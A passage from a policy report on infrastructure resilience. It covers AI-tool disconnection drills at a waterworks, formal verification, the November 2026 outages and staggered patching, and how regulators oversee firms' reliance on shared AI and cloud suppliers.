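2. With the storage tank full, a manager disconnects the tool without warning the shift. The plant runs without it for 24 hours, including the night, when flow is lowest.
3. On a training copy of the screen, an instructor shows a believable but wrong dose and times how long the operators take to question it.
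4. Staff disconnect all vital systems together, working from printed plans, and restore a spare controller from an offline backup.

The last stage is the hardest to arrange, but the Australian Signals Directorate recommends it because testing one system at a time can miss dependencies the systems share. The team might find that the pump controllers get the time from a clock on the office network. After each disconnection, operators don't act on the tool's proposals for a day and compare them with their own, because the tool missed data while disconnected. Operators would also benefit from an outside test. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA has begun assessing whether selected operators can work in isolation.

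CISA tells operators to ask whether they need an AI tool before buying one, and to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. For chlorine dosing, a utility could use a controller that adjusts the dose to the flow and correct it with hand tests, which is an old and well-understood method.

### Repairing the software that everyone shares

The utility can limit the damage from flaws in the software it buys, but the software's developers have to remove them. One long-term approach is for developers to switch programming languages. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the part of the computer's memory meant for it. The CrowdStrike sensor did this in July 2024 when it tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. Programmers have to prevent such errors themselves in C and C++, the languages used for much of the world's basic software.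 Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically.

Memory safety mainly stops attackers from using a memory error to take control. It does less to prevent outages, because a program that detects an error still has to handle it. If the CrowdStrike sensor had detected its error and halted, Windows could still have crashed. Memory safety also doesn't protect the software that a program runs on. Java is memory-safe, but the critical flaw found in November 2026 was in an optimisation included in every copy of Java. Rewriting old programs is a huge job. AI can speed it up, but CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities over 10% of the time.

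Another approach is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Testing can only sample a program's behaviour, since there are more than 10^240 possible inputs of just 100 bytes, but a proof covers every input. Nobody needs to trust an AI that writes the proof, because a separate program checks each step. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that this suits language models well because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

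Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. The proof of seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, some of which it had to patch before the proof could succeed.

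The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds unusual inputs to open-source software to find crashes. Each test enters a library at a particular point. For 239 of these entry points, Claude proved that the compiled test program would finish normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

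This guarantee is strong but narrow. It does not cover parts of a library that the test programs never reach, or programs that do several things at once. It also does not show that the answers are right, so a library that calculated the wrong chlorine dose without crashing would pass. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of chip much less common than the x86 chips in most servers and office computers. The same source code becomes different instructions on an x86 chip, and those instructions need their own proof.

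*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover the whole run of an ordinary Linux program on x86. Like Anthropic's proofs, it is about the compiled program, so it holds even if there is a bug in the compiler, the tool that translates source code into instructions.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes describing the program and its correct behaviour accurately. They work for a firm that sells verification, but their point still holds. Errors can also occur in underlying software that the proof doesn't cover. The programmer kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used to write the proof (*Lean proved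 this program was correct; then I found a bug*).

Verified code also has to replace the code already in use. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, a post on the blog astrangeattractor, says better AI may not remove this barrier because organisations are slow to change. The waterworks would get a verified library only after the pump supplier built it into a new version of its software, an assessor approved that version, and the plant reached its next shutdown.

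## Can urgent patching cause the outages it is meant to prevent?

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had serious outages. Officials linked only the NSA's outage to security patching, specifically of the PHP flaws that AI had helped find.

| Organisation | Date | Duration | Main effect | Stated cause | Security patch? |
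|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–13 November | 23 h 50 min | Customers worldwide lost email and other services | Defect in a July server update, exposed by heavy load | Microsoft did not say |
| FAA | 13 November | 4 h 45 min | No departures nationwide | Flood of data on an old network, root cause still under investigation | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | About a day at most | Customers could not reach accounts, and payments ran late | Software bug in the bank's own equipment | The bank did not say |
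| Apple | 17 November | Apple gave no figure | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare disrupted | An internal update | Apple did not say |
| NSA | 17–19 November | Three days | Classified internal network disrupted | Maintenance, which officials linked to PHP patches | Yes |

### What went wrong in each case

Microsoft's outage began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), which summarises the company's final report. Most users of Exchange Online, its email and calendar service for organisations, could not reach their mailboxes. In the final report, Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden defect in its gateway servers, which pass traffic between users and the service.

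A fix for an earlier problem had introduced the defect in July. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it rolled out the fix over several weeks and then ran it worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Its load tests had used older, weaker machines that were less prone to the fault. On 12 November, nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was out of service, traffic from the messaging service Teams had moved onto the same gateways, and American demand was at its peak. Servers began to freeze, and their traffic moved to the remaining ones, which also froze. Within two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding. If total traffic stayed the same, each server still working faced at least five times its normal share.

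Restarting the servers did not help, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said the company's usual ways of undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*), so engineers had to write a new update.

The FAA stopped all departures at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November. According to the agency's account, reproduced in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the 22 centres that control traffic between airports. The roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Operators cancelled 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop. Investigators found excess traffic at a radar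 site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where the network company L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

The technical issue at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November also affected other banks' customers. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) report in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* that payments between Chase and other banks were slow on Zelle, a transfer service that several large banks own. Chase called this "not a systemic issue" because other banks' own systems still worked. That describes the fault fairly, but the delays for other banks' customers were still a mild cascade. By about 1 a.m. in New York, Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* (2026) had reported that Chase had restored normal processing.

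Less is known about Apple's outage the next day. Apple said an internal update caused it, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

The NSA said only that its network had gone down "during scheduled routine maintenance", but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in a television interview that some systems had not come back up after staff patched them for the PHP flaws. Multiple sources cited in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* agreed. The agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening. It then staggered their arrivals because logging in strained the network more than anything else, according to a source in Matishak (2026), *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*. The same source said classified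 work continued. By 20 November the agency was back to "normal conditions, with exceptions", according to Matishak's *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (2026).

### Were the outages linked?

Clayton, speaking for the Trump administration, told a House committee on 18 November that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to Gooding (2026), in *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*. The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, said his agents had found no sign of malicious activity. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, had earlier suggested on television that AI might be responsible. He told the committee he was 98% confident that foreign adversaries were not involved, according to Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch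 for tech*.

Senator Mark Warner, a senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, suggested that AI may be contributing to outages indirectly. AI tools find weaknesses so quickly that organisations feel pressed to patch them "immediately, often all at once", he argued, and old systems cannot handle such rapid change. *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) also quotes Steven Jackson of Cornell University, who said it is hard to repair one part of such a system without breaking another, especially under time pressure. Kalle Lyytinen of Case Western Reserve University added that companies are cutting the staff who understand how these systems fit together.

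Warner and the administration can both be right. If an organisation makes 100 changes a month and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious outage, it has about a 10% chance of an outage that month. Doubling the number of changes raises this to 18%, and if rushing also doubles the risk of each change, it rises to 33%. If many organisations rushed at the same time, their outages would cluster even if they shared no equipment and did not deal with each other.

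It is much less clear whether this happened in November. The NSA case fits, but Microsoft's faulty update came three months before the PHP patches, and the FAA's contractor was replacing equipment. JPMorgan Chase and Apple disclosed too little to tell. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) attributes most of the outages to software patching, which goes further than the organisations' own statements.

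Walker's figures are also mixed. Downdetector, a site where people report service problems, received nearly 6 million American reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages over 30 days, when five is typical, so the weekly record may reflect how many people use Outlook more than how many systems failed. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software firm Honeycomb, saw little in common between the incidents and described them as ordinary cascading failures. She also pointed out that nobody notices the changes that go well. Testing Warner's argument would therefore require knowing how many patches organisations installed before and after the PHP emergency and what share of them failed.

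There is some evidence that checks are weakening. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, cites data from 22,000 developers in which the number of unreviewed changes rose by 31.3%. It also cites a separate survey in which 78% of 200 engineering leaders reported more incidents traceable to AI-written code. paddo admits that neither source connects particular unreviewed changes to later failures. Microsoft said that AI agents did not cause its outage.

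### How a staggered rollout works

The standard defence against a faulty patch is to install it on a few machines first. A careful rollout has five steps:

1. **Test machines.** Staff install the patch on machines that no customer depends on, then run them under heavy load. These machines should resemble the real ones, including the newest and most powerful.
2. **First wave.** The patch goes to perhaps 1% of working machines. This group should include every common type of hardware but no machine whose loss would stop a vital service.
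3. **Observation.** For a fixed period, monitoring software compares crashes, speed and failed logins on patched and unpatched machines. The period should include a busy time of day.
4. **Automatic stop.** If any measure crosses a limit that staff chose beforehand, the rollout halts without waiting for anyone's approval.
5. **Return to the previous version.** Staff restore the old software on the first wave, using a method they have already tested. If no fault appears, the patch goes to larger waves.

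Skipping the first wave can expose all users to a faulty change at once. On 28 September 2026, Google removed an outdated setting from Firebase Analytics, which developers use to measure how people use their apps. According to Firerun's *Firebase Postmortem Blames a Two-Line Cleanup for iOS Crashes* (2026), Google released the change worldwide at once after it passed its tests, and apps on Apple devices crashed when users opened them. Crash alerts rose within 18 minutes, but Google served the bad configuration for 2 hours and 11 minutes. A first wave with half an hour of observation would probably have limited the crashes to a few users.

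The software that controls a rollout can also fail. Microsoft normally sends a change through five groups of machines over several days, starting with one that holds no customer data. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* describes an earlier outage in which a hidden defect made the deployment system target all five groups at once. Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage*, a service provider's copy of Microsoft's notices, records a defect that let a faulty change bypass the check that should have blocked it.

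Even a staged rollout that works as designed misses some faults. Microsoft's July update passed every stage because the conditions that triggered the defect did not occur together until November. Catching it would have required an observation period of more than three months. A small first wave contains a fault only if the fault stays on the updated machine, and network equipment can spread faults to machines that were not updated. The FAA outage may be an example. L3Harris was installing the new router at one site, and if that router started the flood, it disrupted 17 control centres. Network equipment therefore also needs barriers that automatically cut off a malfunctioning site.

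### When a day's delay is worth it

Delaying a patch leaves machines open to attack, so an operator has to weigh that risk against the risk of a faulty patch. If a patch for 10,000 machines has a 1% chance of being faulty, and a faulty patch brings down every machine that receives it, installing it everywhere at once causes 100 expected outages (0.01 × 10,000). Installing it on a first wave of 100 machines reduces the expected number to one, provided that the operator catches the fault there.

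But waiting leaves 9,900 machines unpatched for a day. If each has a daily chance q of being compromised, we should expect 9,900q compromises. If a compromise does as much harm as an outage, waiting is better only when 9,900q is less than the 99 outages it is expected to prevent, so q must be below 1%. If a compromise does ten times as much harm, q must be below 0.1%. The number of machines cancels out, so the threshold is the same for a small hospital as for a large bank.

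More generally, waiting pays if

q < p × d / (c × t)

where p is the chance that the patch is faulty, d is the share of faults that the first wave reveals, c is the cost of a compromise relative to an outage, and t is the wait in days. With p at 1%, the thresholds are:

| Length of wait | Share of faults caught | Compromise costs the same as an outage | Compromise costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
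| 2.4 hours | All | 10% a day | 1% a day |
| 1 day | All | 1% a day | 0.1% a day |
| 1 day | Half | 0.5% a day | 0.05% a day |
| 7 days | All | 0.14% a day | 0.014% a day |

A short wait is therefore much easier to justify than a long one, and many faulty patches visibly fail within minutes, as Google's and CrowdStrike's did. Operators can also lower q while they wait. If q is 0.5% and a compromise is ten times as harmful as an outage, the operator should patch immediately. A filter that blocks 90% of attacks lowers q to 0.05%, which makes a day's wait worthwhile.

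Nobody knows q when a patch comes out, but the PHP emergency gives a rough idea of its size. A week after that release, the known victims included 24 firewalls, while some 41 million PHP services had been running affected versions. Even 1,000 times as many break-ins would have affected only about 0.06% of those services that week. By that measure, most owners could reasonably have waited a day. But skilled attackers choose valuable targets, so a firewall guarding a government network faced a far higher risk than a bakery's website, and a break-in there could do thousands of times as much damage as an outage. An operator should estimate q and c separately for machines that attackers can reach from the internet and for those deep inside its network.

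The calculation also understates the value of staggering, because the 100 expected outages represent a 1% chance of losing all 10,000 machines at once, which does more harm than 10,000 separate outages. Compromises can cluster too, since one working exploit may succeed against every unpatched machine.

Delaying all changes does not solve this problem. In *The Freeze Paradox*, a talk at QCon San Francisco (2026), two Netflix employees warned against halting all changes after a failure. A freeze delays security patches, and the whole backlog is released at once when it ends, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a new fault.

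### When everyone patches on the same day

A faulty patch becomes a common-mode failure if every organisation installs it on the same day. If ten hospitals in one city do so, there is a 1% chance that all ten lose their computers together and ambulances have nowhere to go. If two hospitals install it first and the other eight wait a day, those eight can still take patients.

Each hospital could instead try the patch on a few of its own machines first, and a large one should. But a clinic with one server or a waterworks with one pump controller can't do this, so it has to rely on other organizations to test the patch. Waiting helps only if those organizations patch first and report what happened.

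This gives every organisation a reason to let others patch first. If they all wait a day for news from each other, they all remain exposed and learn nothing about the patch. Organisations in the first wave bear the risk of a faulty patch for the others, although they are also protected sooner. It would be reasonable to give them something in return, such as having the supplier's engineers on call during the installation. The first wave should also be spread across regions, so that a faulty patch doesn't disable every hospital in one city.

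### Who could order the waves?

Software suppliers that deliver updates directly are the obvious candidates to stagger them, since they control the timing and can see crashes across many customers. Microsoft already staggers changes to its own services. But a supplier does not usually know which hospitals back each other up or which substation feeds a pumping station. Open-source projects such as PHP have even less control, because they publish a patch and anyone can install it. For that software, hosting companies and the distributors who package it would have to stagger the updates.

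Governments know more about which services depend on each other, but their deadlines can push everyone to patch at once. For the PHP flaws, CISA gave all federal agencies the same deadline. It could instead give a small, varied first group a deadline of hours and everyone else a day or two more, with an exception for any machine already under attack. That would cover government systems but not private banks, hospitals and power companies.

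Mullin proposed a weaker measure for the private sector. He told the House committee that the administration would hold a call with companies about warning their customers before an upgrade, but added, "We're not pressuring the industry to do it." Advance notice would help a hospital avoid scheduling maintenance on the same night as its supplier, but it would not decide who goes first. It is also risky for security patches, because attackers would learn that a flaw exists and the notice may prompt a leak like the one before the PHP release.

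It would probably work for suppliers and distributors to schedule the patches, while each sector tells them in confidence which organisations must not go down together. The list would need protection, because an attacker who got it would know which essential services were still unpatched and for how long.

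## How do regulators deal with many firms relying on one AI supplier?

A bank can ask its AI supplier about data centres, backups and recent tests, but it can't find out how many other banks plan to switch to the same backup on the same day, because banks don't share such plans with competitors. Only an authority that can demand every bank's plans can count those banks.

### What a single firm cannot see

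Suppose twelve banks use supplier A's model to check payments for fraud, and each has chosen supplier B as its replacement. B has spare capacity for three of them. Each bank's plan would work if only that bank had to leave A, so each plan would pass an internal review. But if A fails, at least nine of the plans fail too. A bank that learned of this could pay B to reserve capacity, but unless B bought more equipment, the shortage would move to another bank.

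Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that when many firms rely on one AI supplier, their sector has a weakness that no firm can see or fix by itself. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems most important to UK financial firms, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). While 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they had built themselves, only 24% did so for systems from outside. Most relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts instead.

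Finance has the most developed rules for this problem partly because its firms depend on each other directly. A bank that can't send payments soon leaves other banks short of money they were expecting. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments also made certain authorities, such as the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), responsible for the stability of the whole financial system. These authorities began to worry about banks' shared dependence on a few cloud companies before language models became common.

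### Impact tolerances, registers and exit plans

British rules require financial firms to identify the important business services they provide to customers and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the longest or largest disruption before the harm becomes unacceptable. Firms must then map the people, systems and suppliers behind each service and test whether they could stay within the tolerance in a "severe but plausible" scenario. These duties took full effect in 2025.

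A bank might have a tolerance of 24 hours for sending customers' payments. A supplier's AI model screens 50,000 payments a day and holds back 1,000 as suspicious, the most that the bank's 25 investigators can check. In the test scenario, the model is unavailable for three days and the bank returns to older fixed rules, which hold back 3,000 payments a day. After one day, 2,000 payments are waiting. The investigators can clear only 1,000 of these on the second day, so about 1,000 customers wait too long and the bank exceeds its tolerance, although its payment system never stopped. To stay within its tolerance, the bank could train another 50 investigators, or hold back only large payments and accept more fraud.

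The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems and report incidents. Each firm must also keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors can combine these registers to find suppliers that many firms share, as long as the firms have listed their suppliers' suppliers. British firms will have to report more about their suppliers from 2027, according to *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, a note by the law firm Linklaters.

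For important services, firms also need an exit plan, which sets out how they would leave a supplier without interrupting the service. For an AI model, the plan has to cover testing the replacement as well as moving data, because a new model may respond differently to the same instructions. If testing takes six weeks and the impact tolerance is 24 hours, the firm needs a fallback to use until testing is finished.

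### Supervising the suppliers themselves

These duties fall on financial firms, which have little power over a much larger supplier. A 2023 British law therefore lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, then jointly oversee the supplier.

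The regulators can demand information and make rules for the supplier, according to the Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists possible requirements, including scenario tests, self-assessments, reviews by outside experts, and incident reports to both regulators and affected firms.

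| Regime | Suppliers designated | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties, first group | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle | In force from 13 July 2026 |
| UK critical third parties, second group | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 | Announced 17 November 2026 |
| EU, under DORA | 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft | First list published November 2025 |

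Britain's second group of critical third parties provides financial data, investment software and payment services (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine British designations, and the first EU list contained no company whose main business is developing AI models. A-Team Insight points out in *DORA CTPP List Published, But Who's Missing?* that the EU list also left out suppliers behind some of the most disruptive recent incidents at banks and brokers.

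The British regime for critical third parties may reach some AI services indirectly, because Google develops its own models and Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their clouds. But it covers only services that the Treasury considers systemic, and the Treasury did not name those services when it announced the first four suppliers. Designation also doesn't prevent outages. Microsoft's email service failed for almost 24 hours in November 2026, four months after the company was designated.

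European supervisors have less direct power. Under DORA, they can inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes, and the supplier must either comply or explain its refusal. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using the supplier. If hundreds of firms depend on it, such an order could cause the disruption regulators want to avoid, so the threat is most credible against suppliers that are easy to replace.

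### What the financial authorities have said about AI

The FPC has grown more worried in the past year. In April 2025 it named four areas to watch: AI in banks' and insurers' main decisions, AI in financial markets, failures at AI suppliers, and cyber attacks. A year later it judged that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that endangered the financial system, but that the risk could rise quickly. By 26 November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability. It said AI agents and open-weight models were contributing to deeper links across the system "through common technologies and providers".

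The committee also examined how AI agents at different institutions might react to similar information. It was concerned that the agents could make markets more volatile and leave firms short of cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded on 20 January 2026 that regulators were not doing enough. It called for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. In her reply of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), she wrote that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier if its failure would endanger financial stability. By early December, the Treasury had designated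 the major cloud companies but not the companies that mainly develop AI.

Breeden said the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and markets, and adding AI to cyber and operational tests. It was also working with foreign authorities on simulations of AI traders, to learn when they might all buy or sell together. She gave no results, so her letter is less informative about this danger than Ross and colleagues' simulated market, in which AI traders followed the same false commentary.

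The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, warned in November 2024 that dependence on a few AI suppliers could create systemic risk. A second report, in October 2025, covered how authorities could monitor this dependence. Andrew Bailey, who heads both the FSB and the Bank of England, told the G20 in August 2026 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

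The European Central Bank found in November 2026 that institutions can share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If one bank uses a model to score loans and another uses it to detect fraud, a supervisor who compared only their loan decisions would miss that both banks depend on the same model.

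### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act regulates companies that develop general-purpose models, whoever their customers are. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, partly on the basis of how many businesses use it. Developers must test these models, including with deliberate attacks, and must reduce any systemic risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

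The Act helps with correlated failure mainly by requiring someone to look for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses before they reach thousands of customers. A bank has neither the access nor the staff to do this. But the Act does not require developers to keep a service running, hold spare capacity or help customers move to a competitor. It counts disruption to critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible, so a three-hour outage would probably not qualify.

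Financial rules and the AI Act therefore leave a gap between them. Suppose a developer's update makes a model slightly worse at reading payslips. The developer's safety tests don't detect this because they cover cyber attacks and other severe dangers. A software company has built the model into a product for 40 lenders, but nobody there checks how well it reads payslips after the update. Each lender is responsible for its loan decisions, but the service seems to work normally and the lender doesn't know the model has changed.

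*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a regulated firm may not know about a risk in its supply chain. A supplier may keep the information confidential, may not know that it has created the risk, or may have made a component that causes trouble only in combination with someone else's. The paper proposes that the regulated firm keep the main responsibility, but that developers and intermediaries share it according to what they know and control. Microsoft funded the research and would be one of the companies sharing that responsibility.

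The gap is wider in Britain, which has no general law on AI models. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed powers that Britain lacks, including powers to examine models, require incident reports and stop dangerous systems. The government had proposed a partial remedy in October, a new clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith's critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based.

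### The case for using the rules that already exist

Shelby argues that most AI rules and standards concern whether a system is trustworthy, meaning safe, fair and well documented. Resilience rules are based on the assumption that any system may fail, and they concern whether the service would continue. An accurate, fair and carefully supervised model can still be a single point of failure for a payment service. Different departments often handle trustworthiness and resilience, so a bank may examine a model for bias without adding it to the list of systems its payments depend on.

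Shelby's remedy needs no new law, because the resilience rules already cover any technology that supports an important service. The paper recommends that firms find every AI component behind each service, including those hidden in purchased products, and sort them into four tiers:

| Tier | Importance to the service | If the AI fails | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No workable alternative | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create an alternative |
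| 2 | High | Another supplier or a simpler method can take over | Rehearse the change regularly |
| 3 | Low | No workable alternative | Watch that the AI does not spread into important services |
| 4 | Low | The firm can easily replace it | Apply ordinary checks |

A component can change tier even if its software stays the same. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a call centre as a fallback, which puts the assistant in tier 2. If the firm then cuts call centre staff because the assistant works so well, the assistant moves towards tier 1. Shelby concludes that a documented fallback does not count as a control if it lacks resources.

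Shelby's reading of the rules is convincing, and applying it would make firms look for dependencies they now miss. The method itself has less support, because Shelby illustrates it with invented cases and has not tested it on real firms. Shelby also concedes that only authorities can see dependence across a whole sector.

### Entrenchment, exit and silent errors

Designation could strengthen the large suppliers it is meant to control. A bank's directors may feel safer buying from a company that three regulators watch, even though the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation. A growing competitor might also face heavy costs once it became important enough to designate. But smaller suppliers avoid those costs, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the cloud market long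 before Britain designated them. The regime is too new for anyone to measure its effect on competition. Regulators could reduce the risk by requiring designated suppliers to make it easier for customers to leave.

Exit plans are a harder problem because reviewing them does not create capacity. In the earlier example, a regulator that read all twelve banks' plans would discover that B could take only three of the banks. Someone would have to pay for equipment that stands idle in normal times, or the regulator would have to decide which banks come first. Tests have also shown that different models can make many of the same errors, so a replacement may not help a firm that is leaving because of wrong answers.

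An impact tolerance that counts only hours of downtime misses silent errors, where the service keeps running but gives wrong answers. Shelby wants tolerances to cover correctness too, by setting a level of error at which the firm treats the service as failed. The firm would have to keep checking samples of the model's answers, and if the samples are small, it will be slow to notice a change in accuracy.

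Suppose a bank makes 10,000 decisions a day with a model that gets 2% of them wrong, and staff check 200 of each day's decisions at random. They normally find about four errors. If they raise the alarm at ten errors, they will have a false alarm about once every four and a half months. If an update then doubles the error rate to 4%, they have a 28% chance of noticing on any given day. It takes them three and a half days on average, during which the bank makes about 700 extra wrong decisions.

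If ten such banks use the same model and pool their checks, they check 2,000 answers a day between them. They would normally find 40 errors, and about 80 after the update. An alarm set at 57 errors would cause no more false alarms than before, and it would catch the change on the first day more than 99% of the time. This works only if the update affects all the banks in a similar way and they count errors by the same standard. A financial regulator could set that standard and collect the results without revealing any bank's figures to its competitors.

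### Which parts suit power, water and health?

Registers would transfer most easily. A health authority that collected them from every hospital might learn that products from five different companies use the same model, which no hospital could discover alone. Regulators would have to keep the form short, because a small hospital or water company may have nobody to fill it in. They would also have to protect the results, which would show an attacker where one break-in could do the most damage.

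Impact tolerances would need to be set in physical units as well as hours, like the delivery targets that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. Tolerances for wrong answers would have to be much stricter than in finance, because a hospital can't take back a dose the way a bank can usually reverse a mistaken payment and compensate the customer. For some decisions no uncorrected error is acceptable, so the model's output has to be independently checked before it affects a patient.

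Exit plans would work poorly where AI is built into equipment. A bank can redirect its requests to another model, but a utility might have to replace a pump controller meant to last 20 years. For such equipment, regulators would do better to test whether staff can switch off the AI and keep the plant running.

To supervise a supplier directly, a regulator needs legal power and expertise. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let British regulators designate critical suppliers to services such as energy, water and health. If each regulator then studied only its own sector, a cloud company might face four sets of similar tests, none of which examined what would happen if banks, hospitals and power companies all needed its engineers on the same day. The three financial regulators avoid part of this problem by overseeing each supplier together, and regulators in other sectors could join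 them in testing the suppliers they share.

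## How can governments protect their own systems?

Governments also run essential services that are harder to replace than a bank's. A customer whose bank fails can open an account elsewhere, but no company can issue a passport or decide who owns a piece of land. The records behind these services often exist nowhere else, so if an AI tool corrupts a land register, there may be no other copy to check it against. Governments also coordinate recovery when other organisations fail, as the FBI and CISA did during the PHP emergency.

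When several agencies share an AI system, one failure can disable both a service and the agencies that would respond to its loss. Suppose that after a flood, the welfare office, the ambulance service and the emergency management agency all use one model to check claims, rank calls and decide where to send supplies. If the model's supplier has an outage, the people who would normally arrange help for the welfare office are working on paper too. An error that nobody notices could be worse. If the model misreads addresses in one district, all three agencies neglect the same people, and the mistake looks correct because their records match. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) warns that military planning systems also fail quietly, and that the error surfaces in the crisis they were meant to resolve. Ondrejka's company sells such software and would gain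 from the government test range the article calls for.

### The American response to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and gave it to more than 40 organisations instead of releasing it publicly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, which helps protect civilian federal systems, was not among them. The NSA was already using the model, and the Commerce Department was reportedly testing it. CyberScoop (2026) reported that Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said on 28 April that no federal agency had deployed the model. He may have been excluding tests and intelligence agencies.

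CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, about two months after the announcement, but without clear White House guidance on using it (DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). Technology chiefs at other agencies had been asking companies what the model could do because the White House had told them so little (Washington Technology (2026), *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*). By early July, CISA was scanning government code with Mythos. Sources told Reuters that it had found many vulnerabilities, but Reuters could not establish how serious they were (Insurance Journal (2026), *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code*).

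Tech & Business' *White House Races to Identify Critical Infrastructure Vulnerabilities*, a short summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a task force that looked for weaknesses in power grids, telecommunications and other essential systems before Anthropic and OpenAI released more capable models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, led the task force and coordinated the White House's work on these models. The task force used technical assessments and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined attack. Officials didn't disclose the systems involved or a timetable, so outsiders can't judge what it achieved.

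On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told CISA to issue new directives to civilian agencies within 30 days, and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in the same time. It also called for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. If Anthropic had done this with Mythos, federal scanning could have begun in early March, three months before CISA got full access. But the order doesn't promise early access to any particular agency, so CISA could still have to wait.

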